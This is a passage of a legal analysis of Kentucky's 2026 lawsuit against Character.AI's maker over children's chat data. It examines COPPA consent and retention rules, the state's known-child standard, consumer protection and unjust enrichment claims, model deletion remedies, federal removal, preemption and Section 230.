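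Suppose the company sets a stricter threshold, and the model flags ten of the children and one older user. About 91% of the flags are correct, so a court could more easily treat a flag as knowledge that the user is under thirteen, especially if other information in the account supported it. But the stricter threshold also misses half the children, which makes it worse as a safety measure.

How the company uses its age estimate also matters. If it labels a user "under 13" and closes her account but keeps her chats for training, it can hardly say that it believed the label only when closing the account. It could reply that it acted out of caution, as a shop may ask a young-looking customer for identification without knowing that the customer is underage. This is a good reply for a temporary restriction that the user can challenge, but a weaker one if the company keeps the label and relies on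 it for months.

Treating every suspicion as knowledge would also give companies a reason not to look for child users at all. But if no estimate counted as knowledge, a company could build an accurate age model and use it to choose characters or advertisements while ignoring it when applying privacy protections. A sensible rule would treat a weak estimate as a reason to check further, and a reliable estimate that the company acts on as knowledge. No Kentucky appellate court appears to have decided whether an age estimate counts as knowledge.

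### How a parent gives consent

Before asking for verifiable parental consent, the operator must send a parent a direct notice explaining what information it wants to collect, how it will use that information and whether it will disclose it.

Accepted methods include:

- a signed form returned by post, fax or electronic scan
- a payment card transaction that notifies the account holder
- a telephone or video call with trained staff
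- a check of the parent's government identification against a database
- questions that a child would find difficult to answer
- a comparison of the parent's photo identification with a live image of the parent's face, followed by human review

Operators that do not disclose a child's information to others may use simpler methods of getting a parent's consent. One is an email to the parent followed by a confirming step, such as a second message. The amended rule allows a similar method by text message. An operator may collect a parent's contact details to ask for consent, but must delete them if the parent doesn't respond within a reasonable time.

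Character.AI's activity report for parents does not appear to meet these requirements, because it arrives after the teenager has used the service and includes no request for a parent to approve data collection. A child could also avoid the report by changing the email address on the account, according to news coverage that the Kentucky Attorney General cites in paragraph 112.

Consent covers the uses that the notice describes. A parent's consent to the use of a child's messages to generate replies would not automatically permit the company to train a model on them. The operator must also let the parent review the child's information, ask for its deletion and refuse further collection.

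### The amended COPPA rule

The FTC published amendments to the COPPA rule on 22 April 2025. They took effect on 23 June, and operators generally had until 22 April 2026 to comply. Kentucky filed its lawsuit before that deadline, but a court order about future conduct could apply after that date.

The amended rule has stricter limits on retention. An operator may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it was collected, and may not keep it indefinitely. The operator's online privacy notice must include a written retention policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timetable for deletion. A company that stored a known child's chats in case they later proved useful for training would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

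The FTC had already challenged a similar practice at Amazon, which agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and had failed to honour some deletion requests. Amazon had argued that it needed the recordings partly to improve speech recognition. The case suggests that companies cannot justify keeping children's data permanently just because it helps them improve AI.

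The amended rule also requires separate parental consent before an operator discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC said that disclosing information to train or develop AI is not integral. A parent can therefore allow a child to use a chatbot but refuse to let the operator share the chats with another AI developer.

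The new rule on disclosure is narrower than a general ban on training with children's data. If Character Technologies trains its own model on its own servers, that alone does not disclose the chats to a third party. The company still needs parental consent for the training, but not necessarily a second, separate consent. Kentucky mainly accuses the company of improving its own model, so the retention limits and the ordinary consent requirement fit the allegation better than the disclosure rule does.

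Character.AI might object that a Kentucky law passed in 2024 cannot include federal requirements written in 2025. The legislature referred to COPPA without saying whether it meant the law as it stood then or with regulators' later changes. Kentucky could answer that complying with COPPA has always meant complying with the FTC's current rules, and that a business would gain little from following an old version for the state and a new one for the federal government. The dispute would affect the 2025 requirements more than the basic consent requirement, which has applied since 2000.

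### Four users

Consider four Kentucky users whose chats Character.AI still stores in 2026. None has a parent who consented to the collection.

The easiest case for the state is a 12-year-old who entered her real birth date. If the company accepted her registration, its records show that she was under 13, and all her chats are sensitive data, including her requests for jokes and homework help. If the company rejected her registration and collected nothing further, the state has no chats to complain about.

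An 11-year-old who claimed to be 19 is not a known child on these facts alone. If the service is for a general audience, the company may rely on the age he entered. It can no longer do so if his mother writes to tell the company his age, or if an employee reviewing his account learns that he is in fifth grade. The company should then obtain her consent or delete his data.

The company might say that his earlier chats are not data "collected from a known child", because it did not know his age when it collected them. The wording allows that reading. But storage is a form of processing, and the company would now be storing chats that it knew came from a child. COPPA also favours the state here, since an operator cannot simply carry on after learning that a user is under thirteen.

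The case is harder when an 11-year-old has claimed to be 19 but tells a chatbot her true age. The FTC's guidance on chat rooms suggests that an operator may have actual knowledge if someone in its organisation sees a child's post stating her age, or if someone alerts it to the post. If nobody in the organisation is aware of the post, the operator may not have that knowledge. By analogy, a message that only a language model has processed would not give the company actual knowledge of the child's age.

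That guidance fits a chatbot imperfectly. Software in an ordinary chat room passes messages between people, whereas Character.AI's software uses the child's message to write the reply and may use the child's age again later in the conversation. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the data for sale included risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. The company therefore already used some automated process to draw conclusions about users and store them.

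However, a risk score doesn't identify a user's age, and a model can reply "happy eleventh birthday" without anyone at the company learning how old the child is. The user could also be playing a character or quoting her younger brother. Kentucky's case would be much stronger if an age model had extracted her statement about her age and attached it to her account, or if an employee had read it while choosing chats for fine-tuning. Without something like that, the company probably has the better argument.

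If a 15-year-old enters his real birth date, the company knows his age, but he is not a child under the Act, so the known-child rule does not require his parents' permission. The company needs his own consent only to process messages in another sensitive category, such as a health diagnosis, or to use his data for an incompatible new purpose.

### Users aged 13 to 17

The age limit excludes many of the young people at the centre of Kentucky's lawsuit. The two wrongful-death cases that the state describes at length concern a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl (paragraphs 77 to 91). The known-child rule applies only to children under 13, so it would not have covered either of them even if they had lived in Kentucky after the Act took effect. Better age checks would not change this, because the Act gives no extra protection to teenagers, even when the company has verified their age.

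Some states use a broader test of knowledge, some protect older minors, and some do both. Many of their laws apply if a company "wilfully disregards" a user's age, so a company can't avoid them by ignoring clear signs that the user is young. The table compares selected rules.

| State law | What the company must know | Ages covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky Data Protection Act | The user is a "known child" | Under 13 | The company must follow COPPA |
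| Texas Data Privacy and Security Act | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | Under 13 | The company must follow COPPA |
| New Jersey privacy act | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | 13 to 16 | Consent for targeted advertising, data sales and certain profiling |
| Connecticut privacy act | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | Under 18 | Reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm |
| Maryland privacy act | Knew or should have known | Under 18 | No targeted advertising or data sales |
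| New York Child Data Protection Act | Actual knowledge, or a service primarily directed to minors | Under 18 | For ages 13 to 17, informed consent for processing beyond specified necessary purposes |

In 2023, a year before Kentucky passed its Act, Texas defined a known child to include one whose age the company wilfully disregards. Kentucky's legislators used the same phrase without that definition. The company can cite this as a sign that they chose a narrower test, although they may have followed Virginia's older text without considering the difference.

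A wilful disregard test would help Kentucky in some cases, but it would not make every child who gave a false birth date a known child. Poor age checks alone do not necessarily amount to wilful disregard. The state would have a better case if the company had seen the child enter two different birth dates or had ignored a parent's email. Maryland's "should have known" test is easier to meet because it depends on what a reasonable company would have noticed.

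Texas also has a law on minors, the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act. According to the Texas Attorney General, it prohibits digital service providers from sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission. This prohibition protects teenagers too, but it does not clearly cover a company that trains its own model on chats it keeps.

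New York's law comes closer to addressing Kentucky's complaint about training. A company may process a teenager's data without consent if this is strictly necessary to provide the service the teenager requested, or for certain internal operations, which do not include research and development. A covered company would therefore probably need a 15-year-old's informed consent to train a new model on their conversations. In Kentucky, a company that knows a user is 15 can still treat most of those conversations like an adult's.

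## What do the state's other data claims add?

Most of Kentucky's privacy case rests on laws other than the Data Protection Act. Counts I and II, under the older Consumer Protection Act, cover teenagers' chats and conduct going back to 2022. The state can also seek penalties under these counts without first giving the company time to correct its behaviour. Count V, for unjust enrichment, could make the company give up profits from children's data, although those profits are hard to measure. Count IV adds little, because the privacy laws it cites deal with data breaches, school software and the conduct of government.

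### Deception: reusing chats without telling users

In Count I, the Kentucky Attorney General accuses the company of using old chats for a new purpose (paragraph 122) and of hiding what it did with children's data (paragraph 123). Paragraph 122 refers to "user data", so it covers adults' chats as well.

The state calls these omissions material and "likely to mislead reasonable consumers" (paragraph 125). The FTC uses much the same test for deception under federal law, and treats a fact as material if it would probably affect a consumer's choices. Kentucky would have to show that a reasonable user did not know about the training on chats, and that knowing would have changed what she typed or whether she signed up. That is easy to believe of a teenager confiding in a character posing as a therapist, but harder to believe of one asking for jokes.

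The rest of the complaint does little to support the theory. The public statements the state calls misleading (paragraph 101) are all about safety. Paragraph 102 lists eight things the company never told Kentucky consumers, and training on their chats is not among them.

Kentucky would have a stronger claim if the company had falsely promised privacy than if it had only stayed silent. In paragraph 50, the state argues that what the chatbots write is the company's own output, not a third party's speech. If the court agrees, Kentucky could try to treat a chatbot's promise of confidentiality, like those reported during the bankruptcy, as a misrepresentation by the company. To do so, it would need to amend its complaint or rely on evidence gathered later.

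The FTC has challenged retroactive privacy changes before. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading products, promised not to share customers' information without their consent, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, and that failing to tell customers about the change was deceptive. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that AI companies could break the law in the same way by quietly changing their terms to allow training on user data.

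Suppose a girl used Character.AI in 2023, when the only use of data the policy mentioned was running the service, and the company added a clause on training in 2025. The new clause would inform people who signed up afterwards, but under the FTC's approach it would not by itself justify training on her 2023 chats. The FTC took that approach in Gateway, but the case settled, and a Kentucky court would not have to follow the FTC.

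### Unfairness: drawing out children's confidences

Count II challenges the company's whole course of conduct. It alleges that the company built chatbots that imitate friends, did not effectively keep young children out, and profited from what children told the chatbots. The claim does not depend on anything the company said or failed to say.

Kentucky calls this unfair by combining two tests that the FTC has used. Under the older test, from 1964, unfairness depends on whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. Under the modern test, which Congress wrote into federal law in 1994, the injury must be substantial, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. Paragraph 133 takes most of its language from the older test and adds the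 modern test's comparison of benefits and injury. The allegation that consumers could not avoid the harm appears in Count I, at paragraph 127.

However, under Kentucky's own statute, KRS 367.170 (*Unlawful acts*, 2023), "unfair shall be construed to mean unconscionable". The state calls the conduct unconscionable (paragraphs 118 and 134) but does not quote this definition or explain how it relates to the FTC's tests.

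Unconscionability is probably harder to prove. In *Conseco Finance v. Wilder* (2001), a contract case, the Kentucky Court of Appeals said the doctrine is aimed at one-sided, oppressive and unfairly surprising contracts, not ordinary bad bargains. Undisclosed training on a child's confidences could well be unfairly surprising, but it would be hard to describe plainly disclosed training on messages that aren't very sensitive that way.

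The state's public policy argument is strongest for children under 13, because COPPA has required parental consent for most collection of their data since 2000. No general Kentucky statute requires consent before a company trains on a 15-year-old's ordinary chats. Character.AI could argue that the legislature considered children's data in 2024 and chose to protect only children under 13.

Injury may be the hardest part of the claim. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily be enough. Training on a chat costs the user no money, and Kentucky does not identify a child whose words the model later reproduced. It could point to the risk that the model might reproduce them. It could also argue that children's chats trained the product to hold children's attention, which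 would tie the data claim to the safety claims that dominate the case. That second argument would require evidence of the signals the company used in training.

**Avoidability and benefits.** A user cannot avoid a practice she does not know about, and American users had no documented setting to keep their chats out of training. The company could answer that she was free to leave private matters out of her chats, but that is weak if its characters invited her to share them. It could also say that training improves a free service for everyone. Kentucky's best reply is that the company could have gotten most of that benefit by training only on the chats of adults who had agreed.

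The outcome may therefore differ from one chat to another. A court could readily call it unconscionable if the company knew that a user was 11, let a character pose as her confidant and trained on what she told it. It probably would not say the same about training on a 17-year-old's request for football trivia under a policy that allowed training.

### What Counts I and II reach that Count III does not

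| | Counts I and II | Count III |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chats | All users in Count I, children and teenagers in Count II | Known children under 13 |
| When | Since the launch in 2022 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Penalties sought | Up to $2,000 for each wilful violation | None |
| Notice before suing | None | 30 days in writing, unless claims about future conduct are exempt |
| Main thing to prove | Deception or unconscionable conduct | Processing without the parental consent that COPPA requires |

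The two consumer protection counts would also apply to people who never paid for Character.AI. According to the legal reference chapter *Kentucky*, the statute's definition of trade and commerce includes the "distribution of any services" as well as sales, and a free chatbot is a service the company distributes.

Kentucky can also sue over practices that have ended. KRS 367.190, as reproduced by USLegal, lets the attorney general "immediately move" in court against anyone who is using, has used or is about to use an unlawful practice. Even if the company stopped training on children's chats, it could still owe penalties for what it did in 2023. The state would have to prove that those violations were wilful, and a company that openly described training in its policy could say it believed the practice was lawful.

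These claims are also easier for other states to copy, because every state has a consumer protection law and many still have no comprehensive privacy law. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny, calls the complaint a template for enforcement nationwide.

### Does the newer privacy law limit the older one?

When a specific statute conflicts with a general one, Kentucky courts first try to give effect to both, and apply the specific one if they can't. Character Technologies could argue that the Data Protection Act is the specific law on personal data, and that the state may not avoid that act's age limit and cure period by using the Consumer Protection Act.

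The argument cannot apply to most of the conduct in this case. The Data Protection Act took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before Kentucky sued, so it could not conflict with anything before that date.

For conduct since then, the text mostly favours the state. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to consumer data privacy and making an appropriation therefor*, the Data Protection Act as passed, has no clause that displaces the Consumer Protection Act. Two of its provisions also suggest that other laws still apply to the same companies. One leaves businesses free to comply with other state laws, and the other requires processors to help with data breach notices under a separate statute.

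The clearest reference to other laws is in the section on enforcement. Under subsection 4 of the Kentucky Legislature's text, nothing in the Act "or any other law" gives private individuals a right to sue over violations. The drafters had reason to add those words because, as *Kentucky Joins the Biometric Trend* (Graham and Miller, 2024) explains, Kentuckians can otherwise sue for the violation of any state statute. The drafters were therefore thinking about how other laws might be used alongside the Act, and they barred private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, from using them that way.

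The company's best evidence comes from neighbouring statutes in the same chapter. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Violation as unfair or deceptive trade practice* (2025) makes any breach of the telemarketing law an automatic violation of KRS 367.170. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Remedies, powers and duties of Attorney General* (2025) carries over the Consumer Protection Act's remedies and adds that nothing in the related sections restricts the attorney general's other powers. The Data Protection Act contains neither kind of clause, so the company could argue that the legislature meant to keep it separate from the Consumer Protection Act.

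A breach of the Data Protection Act is not automatically an unfair or deceptive practice, so the state must prove deception or unconscionability separately. This does not mean that conduct meeting the older law's test becomes lawful because it also involves personal data. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly, *An Act relating to consumer protection*, would have exempted practices regulated by the FTC or other agencies from KRS 367.170, but the 2023 text of the section has no such exemption.

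The deception claim should therefore survive fairly easily, since a company can obey both laws by telling users the truth. The unfairness claim is more vulnerable if the state can show only that the company processed a 15-year-old's ordinary chats in 2026, which the Data Protection Act allows. In paragraph 127, Kentucky also weakens its position by citing the Act as a source of public policy. The company could argue that the state is really suing over a violation of the Act without giving the required notice.

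Counts I and II also help the state because they fall outside the Data Protection Act's exception for internal research, which is probably the company's best defence of training. The exception limits only "the obligations imposed" by that Act, so it does not excuse deceiving users about the research or exploiting children to obtain the data.

### Count IV: four sources that do not fit well

In Count IV, Kentucky says the company handled children's chats without parental consent or adequate security, and so violated the state's "statutory and constitutional privacy protections" (paragraph 143). The state cites two statutes, two sections of its constitution and a court decision.

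**KRS 365.732**, which the Kentucky General Assembly enacted in *An Act relating to the security of personal information* (2014), requires businesses to notify people after a data breach. It applies to any business operating in the state, which would include Character Technologies. But it covers only a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or a financial account number with any code needed to use it. Intimate chats stored under a child's full name would not be covered unless one of those numbers appeared in them.

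The duty also begins only when someone obtains the data without authority and the business reasonably believes that identity theft or fraud has resulted or will result. Kentucky alleges no breach. The statute does not require parental consent or set a security standard, so it covers neither failing the state describes. The state asks for civil penalties under Count IV, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the breach statute does not provide for enforcement by a regulator.

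**KRS 365.734**, from the same 2014 legislation, restricts what a "cloud computing service" may do with student data. The term covers only services "marketed and designed" to give K-12 schools account-based access to computing resources, which is much narrower than the state's shorthand in paragraph 143, "cloud service providers", might suggest. Kentucky itself describes Character.AI as a product for interactive entertainment (paragraphs 2 and 60), and a pupil opening it on a school laptop does not make it a school service.

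Even if the statute applied, it might not forbid the training. It lets a provider process student data without a parent's permission if the purpose is to provide, improve or develop its service. A later sentence forbids processing the data for any commercial purpose, and a court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

Section 1 of the constitution sets out inherent rights, such as life and liberty, and section 10 protects against unreasonable searches and seizures. Both belong to Kentucky's bill of rights, which section 26 describes as an exception to the powers of government. The best-known privacy decision under the state constitution, the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Com. v. Wasson* (1992), struck down a criminal statute. Character Technologies is a private company, so these rights do not ordinarily bind it.

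**The *Kentucky New Era* decision** arose from a newspaper's request for police reports on stalking, harassment and threats from the first eight months of 2009. The city of Hopkinsville blacked out personal details. Abramson's (2013) opinion in *Kentucky New Era, Inc. v. City of Hopkinsville, Kentucky* upheld the removal of addresses, telephone numbers, similar identifiers and juveniles' names. The court applied an exemption in the Open Records Act, which governs public agencies. It recognised people's interest in information "collected from them by the state" but did not create a right against businesses.

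Although Abramson cannot support a separate claim against the company, part of its reasoning could help Kentucky argue in Count I that the training offends public policy. The decision rejected the idea that people lose all privacy in information once they have shared it with someone, and stressed that the context matters. Under that reasoning, a child who tells a chatbot about an illness has shared the fact for one purpose and may still object to its use for another.

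Kentucky law does recognise privacy claims between private parties. According to Without My Consent's *Common Law*, the state's courts accept all four traditional claims for invasion of privacy, including unreasonable intrusion into someone's private affairs. Count IV pleads none of them. They would also raise problems, because the injured person rather than the state normally brings such a claim, and the users typed their messages voluntarily.

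### Unjust enrichment: who conferred the benefit?

To prove unjust enrichment under *Jones v. Sparks* (2009), a Kentucky Court of Appeals decision, the state must show that the defendant received a benefit at the plaintiff's expense, appreciated it, and kept it unfairly without paying for its value.

In paragraph 149, the Kentucky Attorney General says residents gave the company two benefits, an audience it could make money from and their sensitive personal data. Paragraph 148 also lists subscription fees. Treating chats as a benefit is reasonable, because developers pay for written dialogues and human ratings to train their models, and users supplied similar material for free.

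It is less clear that the company gained at the plaintiff's expense. The users provided the chats, but the plaintiff is the state. Kentucky relies on its *parens patriae* authority, a government's power to sue on behalf of its people (paragraph 146), and asks for the money to go to the state or wherever the court directs. The company could also argue that users lost nothing, because they still have the information they typed, and that they received a free service in return. The state answers that the exchange was unfair because the company hid what it was getting from users.

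The terms of service are another difficulty for the unjust enrichment claim. Kentucky courts generally do not allow such a claim where an express contract covers the subject, and the company's terms deal with its use of content. The state could reply that a minor can usually cancel a contract and that deception undermines consent.

### How could a court measure the profit?

Subscription fees are the easiest gain to count, but they pay for the whole service, not just what training added. A court could instead estimate what the company would have paid for comparable conversations, or how much extra profit the training produced. The table applies each method. Its figures are invented, except for the subscription price and the earlier rough estimate of 28,000 Kentucky accounts with a declared age under 18, about 0.13% of US accounts.

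| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription fees | 1,000 Kentucky minors × $9.99 × 12 months | $119,880 |
| Cost avoided | 28,000 accounts × 50 messages × 5 cents each | $70,000 |
| Share of added profit | $6 million profit from training × 0.13% | $7,800 |

If the court included chats from Kentuckians of all ages, as paragraph 149 seems to propose, the last figure would rise to about $81,000, based on the state's 1.35% share of the population. Dividing the profit equally among accounts is crude because some users write far more than others. A few unusual conversations may also improve a model more than thousands of routine ones.

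A more exact method would be to retrain the model without the Kentucky chats and compare how well the two versions keep subscribers. The difference might be too small to detect, because removing one user in a thousand rarely changes a model much. Every state could find the same for its own residents' chats, even if all the chats together were valuable.

The state does not have to remove all of this uncertainty. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution*, an influential summary of the law, a claimant must offer evidence for a reasonable approximation of the wrongful gain, and any remaining doubt counts against the wrongdoer. Kentucky courts can follow that approach but do not have to.

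Count V could also matter more to the two founders than Count III does, because a court could order them to surrender past gains even though they have left the company. Kentucky mentions the licensing deal with Google in its complaint (paragraph 18), but does not say what the founders received or how much of it came from chats.

### Deleting the model

Taking the profits would still leave the company with a model improved by the chats. For that reason, the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy what they built with improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. It issued such orders against Everalbum and WW International, and in 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms developed from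 them.

None of these companies contested deletion all the way to a court ruling, so the orders are weak evidence of what a Kentucky judge would impose on a company that did. They do show that regulators consider deletion workable.

Kentucky does not ask for deletion, but it does ask for "disgorgement of all of Defendants' ill-gotten gains" and could argue that an improved model is such a gain. However, paragraph 151 refers to "proceeds", which suggests money. The state would have a better chance of obtaining deletion under its general request for any other just relief, or by amending its complaint to ask for deletion directly.

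The company would object that destroying an entire model is disproportionate when only a small share of its training data came from Kentucky's children. If the company kept a copy of the model from before it used the disputed chats, a court could instead order it to return to that copy and repeat the later training without them. This would cost much less than building a new model, but it would work only if the company's records show which chats were used to train each version.

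## What defences does the company have, and what has the court done?

Most of Character Technologies' defences under federal law fit claims about what its chatbots wrote better than claims about what the company did with users' chats. Its stronger defences to Count III are the missing notice and cure period and its lack of knowledge that particular users were under 13, both of which come from the Data Protection Act. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling on any of Kentucky's data claims.

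### The court record in 2026

The Franklin Circuit clerk issued summonses for the company and both founders on 8 January, the day Coleman filed the case. The state asked for delivery to the company through its registered agent in Frankfort, and to the company and the founders, who live in California, through Kentucky's Secretary of State, who can accept court papers for defendants outside the state. Each defendant had 20 days after delivery to respond in writing or risk losing by default. The summonses that the Kentucky Attorney General published have blank proof-of-service sections, so they do not show when each defendant received them.

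There is little public information about the case from January to October. News reports describe no motion to dismiss and no attempt to move the case to federal court, though the court's docket may contain filings that reporters did not cover. A long wait for a ruling would not be unusual. TikTok asked a Kentucky judge in January 2025 to dismiss Coleman's separate lawsuit against it and got a ruling 13 months later.

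Coleman filed the unredacted complaint on 7 October, and his office gave a copy to Reuters. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy five days later. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against a company, but some government enforcement actions are exempt.

### Why the state redacted the complaint

KRS 367.250 forbids the attorney general's office to disclose information it obtains with its consumer protection powers "beyond the extent necessary for law enforcement purposes in the public interest". The attorney general was also restricted by his confidentiality agreement with the company, because the complaint included quotations and screenshots from several documents that the company had marked confidential.

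The state therefore asked the court to seal the full version conditionally. Kentucky courts presume that their records are open, but a judge may seal a document if the reasons for secrecy outweigh the public's right to see it. The state argued that disclosure could make witnesses and companies reluctant to hand over material in future investigations.

However, the state took no position on whether the passages should stay hidden as the case went on. It reserved the right to challenge the redactions and said it would ask the company to agree to a less redacted version. The October filing fit that plan, but Horwitz did not report whether the company had agreed to the filing or the judge had ordered it.

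### How another Kentucky judge treated similar defences

The Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) is the closest guide to how a Kentucky court might respond. In it, Judge Kathryn Gabhart allowed the TikTok lawsuit to proceed on 20 February, rejecting defences based on personal jurisdiction, Section 230 and the First Amendment. She did not discuss COPPA, the Data Protection Act or the liability of individual founders.

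Gabhart had to assume that the state's allegations were true and could dismiss the case only if the state could not win under any set of facts it could prove. Her decision does not bind Judge Shepherd, who is hearing the Character.AI case, but he would apply the same standard to a motion to dismiss for failure to state a claim.

Gabhart's order bears directly on the older consumer protection claims. She found the unfairness claim adequate because the state had alleged substantial injury without countervailing benefits. She did not separately ask whether the conduct was unconscionable, which is how the Kentucky statute defines "unfair". If Shepherd took the same approach, the state would have less to show at the outset on Count II.

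TikTok also argued that the state had to plead deception in the detail that Kentucky's rules require for fraud. Gabhart disagreed, and added that the state had identified specific misleading statements anyway. Character Technologies could argue that its case is different there, because none of the public statements Kentucky quotes is about training.

Gabhart accepted that the attorney general may sue to protect the public. This also helps Kentucky against the arbitration clause in Character.AI's terms of service, because the state is enforcing its own laws and never agreed to those terms. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to sue an employer even though the worker had agreed to arbitrate.

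### Why Kentucky disclaims federal claims but cites COPPA

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed it there. It usually has 30 days after being served to do so. Character Technologies cannot use the common ground that the parties are citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. It would therefore probably have to show that Kentucky's claims arise under federal law.

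Kentucky disclaimed federal claims in paragraphs 47 to 49 to prevent that. It says its allegations "do not turn on the necessary interpretation of federal law", and that any federal statutes it mentions only supply the duties, policies or standards behind its claims that the company's conduct was deceptive, unfair and unconscionable.

That explanation fits Counts I and II, which use those three words, but not Count III. Paragraph 137 cites COPPA directly, and a judge could not decide whether the company had obtained proper parental consent without interpreting the federal law.

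Even so, a state claim that includes a federal question does not automatically become a federal case. The leading example of one that did is *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana summarised in its *Opinion and Order* in another state's case against TikTok. The Internal Revenue Service had seized land to collect a tax debt, and the former owner sued the buyer under state property law, arguing that the agency had not given the notice federal law required. The federal government had a direct interest in whether the notice met that requirement.

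In *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), the US Supreme Court set out four conditions for this kind of federal jurisdiction. The federal issue must be necessary to the claim, actually disputed, important to the federal system as a whole, and something a federal court can hear without upsetting the division of work between federal and state courts. Kentucky's lawyers clearly had this test in mind, since paragraph 48 closely follows the wording of the last condition. Count III meets the first condition, but a dispute about whether one company got parents' permission is much less important to the federal system than a dispute about how the government collects taxes.

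A 2026 case against OpenAI supports Kentucky. Florida sued OpenAI in state court under the state's consumer protection law, relying partly on COPPA, and OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Florida asked the judge to send it back, arguing that the complaint also covered matters unrelated to COPPA, such as safety warnings and product testing, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

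The court returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law. The judge also found that complete preemption did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, a federal statute takes over a field so fully that a state claim within it becomes a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI could still raise COPPA as a defence in state court.

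Kentucky had good reasons to stay out of federal court. It could have sued directly under COPPA, but probably not in Kentucky. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Florida had filed its COPPA claim against Meta in the wrong place, because states generally have to bring such claims where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. For Character Technologies, that would be California.

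A federal court might also refuse to hear Kentucky's broader claims. JD Supra's *Michigan Federal Court Narrows Roku Privacy Suit to COPPA Claims* describes a ruling that left Michigan with only its COPPA claims against the streaming company Roku. The judge reasoned that a state law authorising an attorney general to sue does not by itself give the state standing in federal court. A similar ruling against Kentucky could remove the consumer protection counts, the only ones that clearly cover teenagers' chats.

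### Does COPPA override the state's claims?

Under COPPA, a state may not impose liability on an online operator in connection with activities the federal law describes if that liability is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities or actions" under COPPA (15 U.S.C. § 6502(d)). Character Technologies could argue that Congress created a single national system for children's data and that Kentucky may not add its own penalties.

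The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Jones v. Google* (2023). Children had sued Google through their parents under several states' laws, alleging that it tracked them on YouTube without parental consent in order to target advertising. The trial judge dismissed the case, concluding that COPPA barred private claims under state law over the same conduct because Congress had let the FTC and state attorneys general, but not private individuals, enforce COPPA.

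The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It interpreted "inconsistent" state laws as those that contradict COPPA or obstruct its purposes, and held that a state law forbidding the same conduct does neither. For example, a company that must already get a parent's consent under COPPA faces no conflict when a state also requires it. The court also held that adding a state remedy for the same wrong does not make the state law inconsistent. The FTC filed a brief agreeing that COPPA did not bar the claims.

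Google settled the case in 2025 for $30 million, so it led to no further appellate ruling on the point. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2023), a federal judge in California applied *Jones* to a state law on the design of online services for children. She was not persuaded that COPPA overrode the state law, because the state's rules seemed to add to the federal ones without contradicting them. Neither decision binds a Kentucky court.

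The table applies the reasoning in *Jones* to four things that Kentucky might ask of the company.

| Kentucky's demand | COPPA's rule | Does COPPA bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get a parent's consent before using a known 11-year-old's chats | The same | No |
| Pay state penalties for failing to get that consent | Federal penalties | Probably not |
| Tell 15-year-olds that their chats train a model | None, because they are over 12 | Probably not |
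| Verify every user's age on a general-audience service | Operators may rely on the age a user enters | Arguable |

Count III is close to the first row. Complying with COPPA's consent rule also satisfies Kentucky's. The company would reply that Congress gave attorneys general a specific route, which requires them to notify the FTC and sue in federal court, and that Kentucky is avoiding it. This argument is somewhat stronger against a state than against the families in *Jones*, who had no federal route to avoid. But Congress used the word "inconsistent", which is hard to apply to a second enforcer of the same rule.

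The most natural reading of the clause excludes teenagers' chats, because COPPA covers only younger children. The FTC took that position in a 2014 brief in a case about Facebook's use of teenagers' names and pictures in advertising.

The company's best preemption argument is about age checks. If a court imposed penalties under Count II for weak age verification alone, the company could say that Kentucky was punishing it for relying on birth dates, which federal law allows. Kentucky could answer that COPPA does not require age verification but does not stop states from requiring it either. Kentucky could also avoid the problem by focusing on what the company did with the data of children whose ages it knew.

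### Does Section 230 cover data collection?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Because of this law, a person defamed in a social media post can usually sue the author but not the platform.

Whether Section 230 protects chatbot replies is an open question. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, so the company could argue that users supplied part of the content. Kentucky argues that the replies are the company's own output because the company controls the model's training and safety filters (paragraph 50). Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Florida court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major wrongful-death lawsuit over its chatbots.

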